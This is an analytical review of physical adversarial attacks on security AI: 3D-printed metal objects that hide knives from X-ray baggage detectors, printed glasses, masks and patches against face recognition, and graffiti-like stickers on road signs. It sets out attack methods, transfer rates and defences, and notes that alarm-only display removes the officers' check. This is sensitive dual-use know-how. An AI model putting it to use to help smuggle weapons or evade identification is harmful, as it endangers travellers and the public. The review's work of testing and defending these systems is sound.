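The passenger can't alter the pixels of an X-ray image as someone uploading a picture could, because the scanner makes the image and the passenger controls only what goes into the bag. In *X-Adv*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding an object to the bag could have the same effect as altering pixels. They used a computer to design small metal objects that would make a detector fail to recognize a knife in the same bag, had them 3D-printed, and put them through a real scanner. This is the most thorough published test of a crafted object in baggage screening.

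### What an X-ray image records

A camera records light that bounces off surfaces, so a printed pattern can change the picture. An X-ray scanner sends a beam through the bag and measures how much comes out on the other side. If a beam of intensity I₀ passes through a thickness x of one material, the intensity that comes out is

I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

where μ, the *attenuation coefficient*, depends on the material's density and chemical composition and on the energy of the beam. Suppose μ is 0.5 per centimetre. One centimetre of the material then lets through 61% of the beam, and two centimetres let through 37%. A coat of paint with the same coefficient, a twentieth of a millimetre thick, lets through 99.75%, whether it is red or blue. The stickers and printed patterns that fool cameras therefore all but disappear in an X-ray image.

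A scanner's software adds the colours on its screen. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) explain in *CRaFT-XDet* that many scanners measure the bag at a low and a high beam energy, which gives partial information about what each object is made of. For a single material, ln(I₀/I) equals μx at each energy. Dividing the value at one energy by the value at the other cancels the thickness x and leaves the ratio of the two coefficients μ, which differs between materials. The software typically colours organic materials such as clothes orange, metals blue and mixtures green.

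When objects overlap, the fractions of the beam that they let through multiply. If the bag lets through 40% of the beam at some point, and an added object lets through 50%, the scanner measures 20%. An added object can therefore only darken the image, whereas laboratory attacks on photographs can brighten or darken pixels. The overlap also makes training on X-ray images different from training on photographs. *BGM* (2024), which creates cluttered training images by mixing the backgrounds of existing ones, reports that the usual ways of varying photographs often fail to improve detectors of prohibited items.

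### How the gradient reaches the shape

The attacker still controls an object's outline and its thickness at each point, and both of these affect the image. To improve the shape step by step, the attacker needs to know how the detector's loss changes with it. By the chain rule, this is a product of three factors:

(change in loss per change in image) × (change in image per change in thickness) × (change in thickness per change in shape)

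The first factor comes from a surrogate detector and the third from geometry. The second depends on the scanner's image processing, which is secret and varies between machines, so Liu's team simulated it. They scanned samples of known thickness on a commercial machine and fitted exponential curves, of the same form as the equation above, to the resulting colours. The curves fitted closely, and because they are smooth, the gradient can be computed through them. A program could then insert a simulated object into an X-ray image of a bag, compute the gradient, adjust the object's shape slightly and repeat. A penalty on jagged shapes kept the objects printable.

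The object's position has no usable gradient, so the team searched for good positions by reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. They used the surrogate detector to evaluate the positions and ran all these trials on a computer.

Liu and colleagues ruled out the simpler method of covering the knife with metal, because anyone looking at the image would notice and because they use the narrow definition of an adversarial example, under which the knife must stay recognisable. Their experiments applied a looser rule that kept the objects off only the middle of the knife's bounding box, so some of the detector's failures may come from objects that covered the ends of a blade.

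### The attacker in the study

In the paper's black-box setting, the attacker has a surrogate detector for the same task but knows nothing about the one at the checkpoint. The attacker designs the objects to fool the surrogate, packs them in the bag and relies on the attack transferring to the checkpoint's detector. Liu and colleagues rule out query attacks because inspectors will not let anyone repeatedly send bags through the machine.

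These conditions are nearly the same as those for the single crafted input. However, the search for a position starts from an X-ray image of the bag, which most passengers don't have. An attacker without a scanner would have to guess that image. The goal also differs, because the main experiments count any wrong label as a success, while the passenger needs the machine to raise no alarm.

### Results on stored images

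The team first inserted simulated objects into the 1,776 test images of OPIXray, a public dataset of X-rays showing scissors and four kinds of knife. They attacked four detectors, including DOAM and LIM, which members of the team had helped design for X-ray images. In this test, the attacker had access to each detector's weights. The table gives the mAP scores.

| Detector | No added objects | Plain metal objects | Crafted objects |
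|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2 | 61.5 | 19.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9 | 53.1 | 23.3 |
| DOAM | 74.0 | 67.8 | 23.1 |
| LIM | 73.1 | 66.4 | 22.5 |

The middle column is a control, because any extra metal makes a bag harder to read. Plain objects lowered the detectors' scores by 6 to 12 points, which is 12% to 29% of the total drop. The rest comes from the design, but the comparison does not show how much is due to shape and how much to position, because the plain objects were placed without the position search.

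An attacker at an airport would not have the detector's weights. When the team designed the objects on one detector and tested them on another, the second detector scored between 26.9 and 55.1. DOAM scored 23.1 against objects designed on DOAM, but between 38.6 and 55.1 against objects designed on the other three detectors. Transfer therefore weakens the attack, as it does with photographs, but every detector still scored well below its normal level.

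The attack was less effective on HiXray, a dataset of airport images that show batteries, liquids, laptops and other items. Scores fell by about 30 points on average, compared with about 50 on OPIXray. DOAM's score for laptops fell only from 97.1 to 95.5, probably because a laptop is so much larger than the added objects. But objects designed for HiXray's batteries and liquids also worked on OPIXray's knives, reducing DOAM's score to 29.4. The attacker doesn't seem to need to design the objects around the item they are meant to hide.

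### Printed objects in a real scanner

For the physical test, the team printed 16 metal objects designed on DOAM and packed them in boxes with laptops, headphones and other belongings of staff and students. Workers ran the boxes through a commercial scanner common at stations and airports, and the team used 80 of the resulting images as its test set. It then shifted the objects slightly and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, and finally placed them at random in the luggage. The team used three detectors to look for the blades, all trained on other images from its collection.

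| Condition | DOAM | Faster R-CNN | LIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added objects | 91.4 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Simulated objects | 30.3 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| Printed objects at the chosen position | 33.2 | 24.7 | 29.5 |
| Printed objects after small movements | 51.0 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
| Printed objects at random positions | 76.2 | 75.6 | 77.3 |

The second and third rows are nearly the same, so the simulation was good enough for this purpose. The team had fitted it on a different model of scanner, which suggests that an attacker would not need the exact machine. The attack also worked about as well on Faster R-CNN and LIM as on DOAM, even though the team had designed the objects using a version of DOAM.

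The last two rows matter more at a checkpoint. Small movements removed between 31% and 46% of the attack's effect, and random placement removed about 73%. An attacker packs the bag at home, but the contents shift as the attacker carries it and sets it on the belt, and an officer may turn it round. The attacker cannot choose which row applies or find out before the bag is scanned.

Even the last row may overstate the attack's effect. The physical test had no control with plain metal objects, which lowered DOAM's score by 6 points and Faster R-CNN's by 12 in the simulated test. If plain printed objects lowered the scores about as much, ordinary clutter would explain roughly 40% to 60% of the drop that remains at random positions. The method also assumes a suitcase scanned from above in a fixed orientation. A bag that tips onto its side has a different outline and thickness in the scan, which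 could change the image far more than a small shift would. The scores for single classes are also rough, because the test used only 80 images and four kinds of blade. At the chosen position, DOAM scored 66 on one class and 3 on another.

Liu and colleagues used a commercial scanner to make the X-ray images but ran their own detectors on them, because manufacturers keep their detection software secret. They chose Faster R-CNN as a stand-in for that software. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes tests on "a commercial X-ray security inspection system", and its ethics statement suggests that even commercial systems are easy to deceive. The physical test is good evidence that a printed object can fool a detector in images from a real scanner. It is unknown how well the attack would work on a manufacturer's detector, which may use different training images, several views or additional rules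 for raising an alarm.

### Mislabelled knives and missed knives

A detector can have a low mAP and still flag every knife. Suppose 100 bags each contain a folding knife. The detector draws a box around every knife, so the machine raises an alarm on all 100 bags, but 70 of the boxes are labeled as utility knives. The detector has found only 30% of the folding knives under the correct label, so its average precision for that class cannot be above 30. The 70 wrong boxes also count as false detections of utility knives, which lowers the score for that class.

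Every class in OPIXray and in the physical test is a prohibited blade. Liu and colleagues aimed their main attack at the label, so an unknown share of the fall in mAP from 74.0 to 23.1, or from 91.4 to 33.2, comes from errors that would not help a smuggler, such as mistaking one blade for another. The attack also produced many false boxes with high confidence. These lower the mAP, but at a checkpoint a false detection leads to a search just as a correct one does. In the Durham team's tests, plain metal brackets had already set off false alarms in more than a tenth of the bags that contained them.

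The paper does include a version of the attack with the smuggler's goal. Detectors have a "background" class for regions with nothing of interest in them, and the team redesigned the objects to push every box towards that class. Tested on DOAM and OPIXray, the two versions compare as follows:

| Attack | mAP | Missed boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at any wrong label | 23.1 | 1,274 |
| Aimed at making items disappear | 38.8 | 1,632 |

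The detector missed 28% more boxes and produced fewer false ones under the attack that looks weaker by mAP, so that attack is the more dangerous of the two. It is hard to say how dangerous, because the count treats a knife as found only if the detector's confidence is at least 0.8, which is strict, and the paper gives no count for images without added objects. Even without them, DOAM had trouble with some blades, scoring only 41 for straight knives. Under the usual scoring rules, a knife given another blade's label also counts as missed, so the 1,632 misses may include some knives that would still have raised an alarm. The team ran this test only on stored images, and the physical results all come from the main attack.

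For passengers, the important measure is the share of knife-containing bags in which the detector reports nothing, at the alarm threshold an airport would use. The Duke project measured something close to this without an attacker, and its detector missed about 6% of the bags with sharp objects. The published scores for the crafted objects do not show how much the objects would raise that share, if at all.

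### Defences against the objects

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. In the simplest, they pasted random metal-like and plastic-like patches into half of the training images. This roughly doubled DOAM's score under attack, from 23.1 to 46.7, and hardly affected its score on ordinary images. In the physical test, the score at the chosen position rose from 33.2 to 51.2.

Adversarial training did better, but only when the training images contained crafted objects. Training against PGD, which changes pixels all over the image, gave little protection from the objects. An SSD detector trained on images with crafted objects scored 53.5 on OPIXray when tested on new ones, compared with 19.2 for an ordinary SSD detector. This training barely lowered normal performance, but the objects still reduced the score by 20 points on OPIXray. In the physical test, putting the objects in the bag reduced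 the score of a detector trained this way from 91.1 to 59.2.

The third defence was a separate classifier that decides whether an image contains an adversarial object. The team trained it on objects from an older attack and tested it on their own. It classified only 57% to 77% of images correctly, and they concluded that it had failed to generalise. But the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that it gives a random attacked image a higher score than a random clean one, was between 96.5% and 98.9%. The classifier therefore ranked the images very well, and its errors came mainly from a misplaced threshold. A defender could move the threshold, but would need a few examples of the new objects to know where to set it.

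The paper does not describe an attacker who redesigns the objects to beat these defences. The history of defences for photographs suggests that such an adaptive attack would lower the scores again. But an attacker who gets one try cannot find out which defence the airport uses.

The team released its scans as a dataset called XAD so that other researchers could test their own detectors. It has 4,537 ordinary training images and 210 ordinary test images. The team scanned each of these again with crafted objects at four levels of severity. DOAM's score falls from 91.7 on the ordinary test images to 27.5 at the highest level. Real scans are valuable because few laboratories own an airport scanner. But the objects in the dataset are fixed, so a new detector that does well on XAD has only been shown to withstand objects crafted before it was built.

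The team also sent its results and defences to two companies that provide X-ray inspection and to a user of such systems at an airport. The team added that a real attacker would still find it hard to get a prohibited item through, because human inspectors also check the luggage.

### Metal plates under ordinary cameras

In *Beyond Digital Domain* (2020), an earlier study of "metal objects", Yang, Tsai and colleagues made aluminium licence plates that software would fail to detect. The attack relied on a coloured pattern on the plates, which the team filmed with a camcorder and a phone. A baggage scanner would show only a thin sheet of metal without the pattern, so the study is not really a forerunner of this work.

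The plates are still a helpful comparison because the team measured disappearance directly, by counting the video frames in which a detector found the plate. Outdoors, an SSD detector found an ordinary plate in 97.0% of frames and the best of three altered designs in 26.8%. Indoors, the rate fell from 94.8% to 11.2%. The attacker had the SSD detector's weights but not those of the other systems, which included a commercial recognition service. That service found an ordinary plate in 96.0% of the outdoor frames and the altered one in none. Yang and colleagues thus tested a vendor's own software, which the baggage study could not do.

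The altered plate also defeated OpenALPR, a program based on traditional image processing, which found the plate in 0.3% of outdoor frames. Because the attack works on so many different systems, it may not depend on any peculiarity of neural networks. Yang and colleagues observed that all the systems rely heavily on clean characters, and the two designs that left the characters unaltered were less effective and transferred less well. The team also set no limit on the size of the change, so the best design may have just made the plate hard for any program to read.

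Licence-plate cameras also capture more images of each target than baggage scanners do. A detector that finds a plate in 26.8% of frames will usually find it at least once in a few seconds of video, which may be enough to identify the car. A baggage scanner produces only a few views of each bag, so an attack that fails on most video frames could still be worth trying on a bag if it works from every angle the scanner uses.

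### Several views and CT

*X-Adv* tested single images, but machines with two views now outnumber those with one, and most commercial systems run detection on each view separately. The attacker then has to prevent an alarm in both views. Suppose the metal objects hide a knife 70% of the time in the view they were designed for and 25% of the time in a second view at right angles to it. If the two outcomes are independent, the knife gets past both views 17.5% of the time.

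An attacker could instead design one object to work against all the views at once. Researchers have done this with ordinary cameras, using a printed patch that fools detectors that combine several viewpoints, although their first version failed against some newer designs. With X-rays, a single solid shape would have to produce an image that fools the detector in every view, which gives the attacker less freedom than a printed pattern.

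Computed tomography (CT) makes a bigger difference because it measures the beam from many angles and calculates the attenuation at each point inside the bag. The knife and the metal object then appear at separate places in a three-dimensional image, whereas in a flat image the fractions of the beam they transmit are multiplied where they overlap. A neural network that reads CT images may have its own adversarial examples, but there is no obvious reason why objects designed for flat images would fool it.

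These arguments are based on how the machines work and do not yet have experimental support. A non-exhaustive search in late 2026 found no independent replication of the baggage attack and no test of crafted objects on CT scanners or multi-view X-ray machines. When Hossain and colleagues reviewed the robustness of X-ray detectors in 2026, *X-Adv* was still the study they cited for physical attacks. Manufacturers and governments may have run such tests without publishing them, much as the Duke team withheld the false-alarm results of its domain-adaptation method for national security reasons.

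## Airport checkpoints where software and officers share the decision

If a crafted object hides a knife from the software, an officer may still find the knife in the X-ray image or by opening the bag. How likely that is depends on how the airport divides the work between officers and software. Usually, an officer looks at the image of every bag and the software marks anything suspicious. With *alarm-only display*, officers see an image only if the software has raised an alarm, so no officer sees the image when the software misses a knife. EU rules allow this on some machines, and the TSA has begun to test it.

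### Software in use in 2026

The TSA described its plans in *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a May 2026 paper for a regional meeting of the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The TSA uses deep learning to detect prohibited items in carry-on bags. On CT scanners, the software looks for weapons and other non-explosive items as an added layer of security. The agency wants officers to concentrate on bags that have raised an alarm, but insists that the software should support their expertise, not replace it.

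One motive for using software at checkpoints is the officers' workload. David Pekoske, then head of the TSA, told a congressional committee that officers might review more than 6 million images on a busy summer day, and that the agency had found in tests that the work was very fatiguing, according to CDO Magazine's *TSA to Use AI to Detect Prohibited Items at US Airports*.

Two companies announced TSA certifications in 2026. SeeTrue's certification covers its software for one CT scanner model, the Analogic ConneCT. HSToday's *SeeTrue’s AI Screening Automation Software Achieves TSA Certification* reports that the software was running in lanes for passengers enrolled in TSA PreCheck at several US airports before the football World Cup began in June. In August, Passenger Terminal Today reported that Smiths Detection's software, which runs on the company's own CT scanners, had received a certification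 called Level 2AB.

Frankfurt was the first European airport to put such software into regular use, in January 2026, according to Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints* (2026). The airport's operator, Fraport, confirms the roll-out in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*. After several months of joint tests with the German Federal Police, it installed the software on more than 50 Smiths CT scanners across all terminals. In April, Smiths Detection (2026) announced 21 scanners for the new Terminal 3. Fraport stresses that staff make the final decision about any item the software finds, but does not say in its announcement whether they still view the images of bags without an alarm.

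EU law would allow software to examine some X-ray images without an officer. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023), an officer must view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. If the machine also detects explosives automatically, either an officer or prohibited-item software may examine the image.

The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, runs a common test programme for this software. By 28 July 2026, ECAC (2026) had listed products from two developers, SeeTrue and Smiths. Both developers' products met Standard 1, one of three standards in EU law. All the scanners on the list are CT machines. The companies call this result a certification, but ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes it only as an evaluation and leaves approval to national authorities. The Netherlands and Germany had approved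 the Smiths software before ECAC listed it.

Both developers advertise the result as a route to alarm-only display. Smiths Detection (2026) promises that operators can "bypass routine image review", and SeeTrue makes a similar offer. SeeTrue (2026) announced in June that the TSA had demonstrated alarm-only display with its software at Nashville airport, after a demonstration of the company's product in Las Vegas. The company gave no detection or false-alarm rates from either airport.

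### Material and shape

Checkpoint scanners detect explosives and weapons in different ways. They detect explosives largely by material. A CT scanner measures how much each small cube of the bag, called a *voxel*, attenuates X-rays.

*Automated Threat Recognition For Aviation Security Applications* describes two kinds of explosives-detection software that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed for such scanners. One kind learns only from statistics about the target materials, so developers can adapt it quickly to a new threat. The other is a convolutional neural network, which is more powerful but needs much more training data. Both examine small neighbourhoods of voxels and ignore the object's overall shape, because US guidelines prohibit shape as a criterion for detecting explosives. The EU regulation likewise requires explosives detection to work whatever the material's shape,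 position or orientation. People can mould some explosives into almost any shape, so a detector that relied on shape would be easy to evade.

Guns and knives pose the reverse problem. The steel in a knife resembles the steel in an umbrella or a belt buckle, so the software has to rely largely on shape. The gun detector in the Duke–TSA project had learned the shapes of guns, among other features. In *Deep Learning Applied to Weapon's Detection*, a presentation on the project, Christopher Gregory of Smiths Detection discussed the drawbacks of relying on shape, warning that people can reshape or machine some prohibited items to hide them in ordinary luggage.

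The metal objects in *X-Adv* hid blades from detectors of this second kind, so the results are weak evidence about explosives detection. To hide an explosive, an attacker would have to change the scanner's measurement of the material at each point, and a metal object beside the explosive changes those measurements much less in a CT image than in a flat one. Putting a large, dense block in front of the explosive would not help either, because EU rules require explosives-detection machines to raise an alarm for anything that prevents them from detecting explosives. Still, the Livermore work shows that some explosives detectors are also neural networks, and they may have their own adversarial examples.

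Announcements sometimes don't distinguish between detecting explosives and detecting prohibited items such as knives. Smiths Detection describes its Level 2AB product as prohibited-item software, but says the certification shows that it meets the TSA's most rigorous explosives standard. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the certificate covers knives, or how well the software has to detect them.

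### What certification measures

A US detection standard specifies the items a machine must detect, the lowest acceptable detection rate and the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains how the TSA turns such standards into requirements and tests machines against them before buying any. The detection and false-alarm rates are averages over test items, so a machine could meet both requirements comfortably and still miss nearly every knife packed with an object designed to defeat its software.

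The required rates for prohibited-item software in Europe are secret because the EU regulation leaves the details to a separate decision that the Commission does not publish. The public text comes close to a worst-case requirement only for explosives, where the rule about shape, position and orientation covers unusual arrangements as well as typical ones. For prohibited-item software, it requires only that the software be able to detect such items and raise an alarm.

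The TSA's ICAO paper describes a testing strategy still in development. Testers would check whether an algorithm responds to the threat itself or to irrelevant details, which should expose shortcuts like the one the Duke team's detector learned. The paper does not mention inputs designed to fool the software. None of these public documents calls for a worst-case test, though the secret requirements may.

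Such a test would be feasible. The TSA already wants to supplement certification tests with synthetic images made by simulating the physics of the scanner. Liu and colleagues used a similar simulation to design their metal objects, and the printed objects worked about as well as the simulated ones. A government laboratory with access to the manufacturer's weights could search for much worse cases than an outside attacker could find.

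Machines can also get worse after certification. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, found that some explosives trace detectors and bottled-liquid scanners at airports no longer met their requirements. The TSA has since introduced reviews every two to three years, but in February 2026 GAO still considered the problem only partly addressed. The agency cannot test with live explosives at airports, so these reviews measure aspects of the system separately, such as image quality. Good image quality does not protect against an object crafted to fool the detector, because such an object depends on being imaged clearly.

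How quickly screening can be updated also matters if a smuggler's trick becomes widely known. For the standards GAO examined, the TSA took two to seven years to get from a new standard to machines at airports. Software updates can be faster. Less than four months after Smiths first appeared on ECAC's list, its entry included two versions of the detection algorithm.

### How much the officer adds

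Invented numbers can illustrate what is lost with alarm-only display. Suppose the software misses 5% of knives, officers miss 20%, their errors are independent, and every correct alarm leads to a search that finds the knife.

If officers view every bag, a knife gets through only if both the software and the officers miss it, or 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of the time. With alarm-only display, at least 5% of knives get through because officers never see the images the software clears. Suppose a crafted object raises the software's miss rate to 60% without affecting the officers.

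| Bag | Officers view every bag | Alarm-only display |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bag with a knife | 1% get through | At least 5% get through |
| Bag with a knife and a crafted object | 12% get through | At least 60% get through |

The object makes a knife 12 times as likely to get through whether or not officers view every bag, but the increase is 11 percentage points if they do and 55 if they do not. The 60% is only an illustration, since the scores in *X-Adv* do not measure how often a bag with a knife would raise no alarm.

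The alarm-only figures are minimums because officers sometimes look at a correct alarm and dismiss it. Let s be the software's miss rate, h the rate at which officers miss a knife in a bag without an alarm, and d the rate at which they dismiss a correct alarm. The share of knives that get through is then

s·h + (1 − s)·d if officers view every bag

s + (1 − s)·d with alarm-only display

If d is the same in both arrangements, the difference is s(1 − h). In the example, alarm-only display lowers detection by 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percentage points, for ordinary knives and by 48 points for the crafted object. An airport that estimates the reduction from tests with ordinary knives will therefore find it small, even if it would be large under attack.

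Alarm-only display could also make officers better at detecting threats in the images they do see. Real threats are rare, and *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that this rarity makes screeners less likely to detect them. Many airports therefore project stored images of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags to give officers practice and measure their performance.

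Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a knife, and the software flags 95% of bags with knives and 3% of bags without them. Among a million bags, 100 contain knives, and the software flags 95 of these along with about 30,000 bags without knives. An officer who sees only the flagged bags then has 97% fewer images to check, and about one in 317 of them contains a knife.

Only 95% of the knives raise an alarm, so d would have to fall by about 4.2 points to make up for the 4 points. Rested officers might manage that. Against the crafted object, d would have to fall by 120 points, which is impossible.

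The attacker also gains freedom, because a bag whose image nobody sees does not have to look innocent.

### How often officers miss things

Published miss rates for officers vary widely. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the screening of people as well as bags, so they do not measure how often officers miss threats in X-ray images.

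Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare officers and software more directly in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They collected 33,819 images from checkpoints at a hub airport, along with the decisions of more than 100 officers, and ran a detector on the same images. An expert then reviewed the decisions and identified 8,627 images with contraband.

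| Result for images with contraband | Number |
|---|---|
| Officer and software both caught it | 7,448 |
| Only the officer caught it | 339 |
| Only the software caught it | 840 |

Officers missed 9.7% of these images and the software missed 3.9%, but 37.4% of the software's rejections were false alarms, compared with 13.6% of the officers'.

The table has no row for contraband that both officers and software missed, and that number is needed to tell whether their errors are independent. Officers missed 840 of the 8,288 contraband images that the software caught, or 10.1%. If the errors were independent, officers would also have missed about 10.1% of the contraband images that the software missed. That would be about 38 images, in addition to the 339 that only the officers caught. Huang and colleagues count none, and treat all 19,495 images that both cleared as harmless. The expert probably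 overlooked some shared misses. If there were many more than 38, officers and software tend to miss the same bags.

The same counts give an estimate of the effect of alarm-only display. The 339 contraband images that the software cleared would get through, and so would the 840 that the software caught but officers cleared without seeing its alarms. Together these are 13.7% of the contraband, which is more than officers missed on their own, even though the software was better than the officers. Huang and colleagues' table for this arrangement is more favourable because it counts all 8,288 images that the software caught as rejected by officers. The true miss rate probably lies between 3.9% and 13.7%, since an alarm would have drawn officers' attention to some of the 840.

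Requiring both the officer and the software to clear a bag would have stopped all the known contraband, but it would also have stopped 42.4% of all bags, compared with 26.6% for officers alone.

Power banks made up 82% of the images that officers rejected, while all the rare items together, including knives, made up only 1.6%. The software was worse than officers at recognising rare items.

Officers' and software's errors may not be independent, because a blade seen edge-on is hard for both to recognise. If officers missed half of the knives that the software missed, instead of a fifth, the share of knives getting through in the example would rise from 1% to 2.5% for ordinary bags and from 12% to 30% for bags with the crafted object. The crafted object itself might raise the officers' miss rate by cluttering the image, or lower it by looking strange enough to prompt a search. *X-Adv* did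 not test its objects on officers, so h for these bags is unknown.

The software can also change how officers behave. In one experiment, screeners missed more knives when explosives-detection software marked the wrong part of an image than when it marked nothing. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives-detection software. The software helped a great deal when it was good at telling threats from harmless items and the screeners did poorly on their own, but only slightly when they already did well. How far they followed it depended on the share of its alarms that were correct. An officer who finds a knife in only one of every 317 alarms may start to dismiss alarms too readily, which would undo some of the benefit of seeing fewer images.

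### Printed glasses and masks

Airports also combine software with officers to check passengers' identities. Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the one for a stored photograph. At a passport gate, the stored photograph comes from the traveller's passport. In a search for banned people, the software compares each face with every photograph in a database. An attacker may want to avoid recognition, which researchers call *dodging*, or to pass as a particular person, which they call *impersonation*.

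The best-known physical attack uses printed glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and colleagues altered only the colours of the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the face image. They had the weights of the networks they attacked, so they could use the gradient to find colours that would change the networks' output. They looked for colours that worked on several photographs of the wearer, so that a small turn of the head would not spoil the effect. They also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which cameras capture badly, and colours that the printer could not reproduce. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair and attached them to real glasses.

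Three people wore the glasses in tests of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In every dodging test, the network failed to recognise the wearer in at least 80% of the images. Impersonation was less reliable. Of six attempts, two succeeded in every image, two in about 88% of images and two in only about 16%. In one of the better attempts, a man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich. Requiring more confidence before accepting a match reduced the success rate of another attempt from 88% to 75%.

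These rates are higher than a real attacker could expect. The team took the photographs indoors, away from windows, to keep the lighting steady. Images from one session also resemble each other, so success in 88% of them does not mean an attacker would get through on 88 of 100 separate visits. Above all, the wearers had the model's weights, which a passenger at a passport gate does not have.

In *Adversarial Mask* (2021), Alon Zolfi and colleagues printed a single pattern, designed to work for any wearer, on a fabric face mask. In a test that imitated a surveillance camera, the system identified 3.34% of the people wearing it, compared with at least 83.34% of people wearing other masks. Covering the nose and mouth therefore explains only a small part of the effect. The attack is a form of dodging, which is easier than impersonation because any wrong answer is enough.

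### When there is a guard to fool

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that an attacker facing a guard would choose printed glasses. They consider a checkpoint that admits only people on an approved list, so the attacker has to impersonate one of them. The guard may be told to compare each person with the photograph the software has matched. If so, the guard would immediately catch a man whose glasses made the software identify him as Milla Jovovich. The attacker, they argue, would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools the guard as well.

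Such a disguise does not have to be perfect, because people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. David White and colleagues reported in 2014 that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. An attacker can also alter the photograph instead of the face. Also in 2014, Matteo Ferrara and colleagues blended pictures of two people into one passport photograph that commercial software matched to both. A picture that resembles both people may get past an officer too.

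The argument depends on what the guard does. If the guard watches only for odd behaviour and does not compare faces, the attacker just has to avoid looking suspicious, and patterned glasses may be enough. They may also be enough when the software searches for banned people whom the guards do not know by sight, because if it fails to recognise someone, no photograph appears for the guard to compare. The guard is then in the same position as an officer with an alarm-only display, who never sees the bags the software has cleared.

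The argument fails completely at an unattended gate, where a disguise that fools people has no advantage. Printed glasses may have no advantage there either, because the attacker can use anything that works. The company Kneron, which sells its own face-recognition technology, told *Fortune* in 2019 that its staff had fooled a self-boarding gate at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with a photograph on a phone screen. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a report that hackers had fooled the face recognition on the iPhone X.

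Manufacturers respond to such tricks with *anti-spoofing* checks, which try to confirm that the camera is looking at a live face. These checks make crafted inputs more useful to an attacker, because a photograph or a simple mask may no longer work. In *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), Xiao Yang and colleagues used surrogate models to design 3D-printed patches that attackers stick to their own faces to get past both the recognition software and the anti-spoofing checks. In tests, the patches exposed weaknesses in two mobile phones and two automated access-control systems, all commercial products whose weights the team did not have. The attack is better suited to unattended automated doors, because a guard would notice the patch immediately.

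## Altered road signs and production cars

Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but fooling a car with it is harder because the approaching car photographs the sign from many distances and angles, in whatever light there is. Since 2017, researchers have argued about whether an altered sign can keep fooling a car's software under these conditions. Most tested models they had trained or downloaded themselves, but one team tested four ordinary cars that it had borrowed or rented.

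### Stickers that look like graffiti

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They made the stickers look like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing and ignoring. The attacker they assume cannot touch the car or its software, but can change objects the car relies on.

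The stickers worked in every photograph the team took from fixed positions at various distances and angles. When the team drove towards the sign with a camera running, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 84.8% of the video frames they checked. A sticker attack on a second classifier, trained on German signs, worked in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the moving car.

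The team had built both classifiers and used their weights to design the stickers. They argued that an attacker might reconstruct a car's model closely enough to do the same, and that defenders need to know the worst case anyway. The classifiers' task was also easier than a car's, because they received images already cropped to the sign. A car's software first has to find the sign in the whole scene.

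### The objection from distance and angle

Shortly before the sticker results appeared, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that physical attacks would fail against a moving car. Earlier researchers had printed altered images and photographed them up close. Lu's team printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO, a widely used object detector, found.

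| Printed stop sign | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Altered with one gradient step (FGSM) | 57% | 29% |
| Altered with many small steps | 29% | 27% |
| Altered with a search for the smallest change | 34% | 33% |

The two stronger attacks roughly halved detection at the shorter distance and had no visible effect at the longer one. The team attributed this to the camera's fixed resolution, which blurs fine patterns at a distance. A car might misread the sign for a moment, but it would read most frames correctly and make the right decision.

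The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too, which left little room for an attack to make things worse. In a separate test on a classifier, one attack became stronger with distance. The classifier recognised 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but only 7% and 30% at 1.5 metres. This fits the team's broader point that a pattern works best at a particular distance.

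None of these attacks were designed to account for distance. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. They thought that if no one could, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Optimising over many views

Anish Athalye and colleagues soon showed that it could be done. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for one change that works on average over many simulated views:

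minimise over δ: E[ L(v(x + δ), t) ], with v drawn at random from V

Here x is the image of the object, δ is the change, t is the label the attacker wants and L is the loss for that label. V is a collection of possible views, and each v turns, shrinks, brightens or blurs the image as a camera might. In each round, the attacker draws a batch of random views, computes the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and uses it to adjust δ. The attacker can also limit the size of δ.

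Suppose one pattern makes a classifier give the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 at five metres, but only 0.1 at ten and fifteen metres. A second pattern gets 0.7 at all three distances. With the usual loss of −ln p, where p is that probability, the losses at five metres are 0.01 and 0.36, so an attacker who considers only that distance chooses the first pattern. Averaged over the three distances, the losses are 1.54 and 0.36, so an attacker who uses the average chooses the second.

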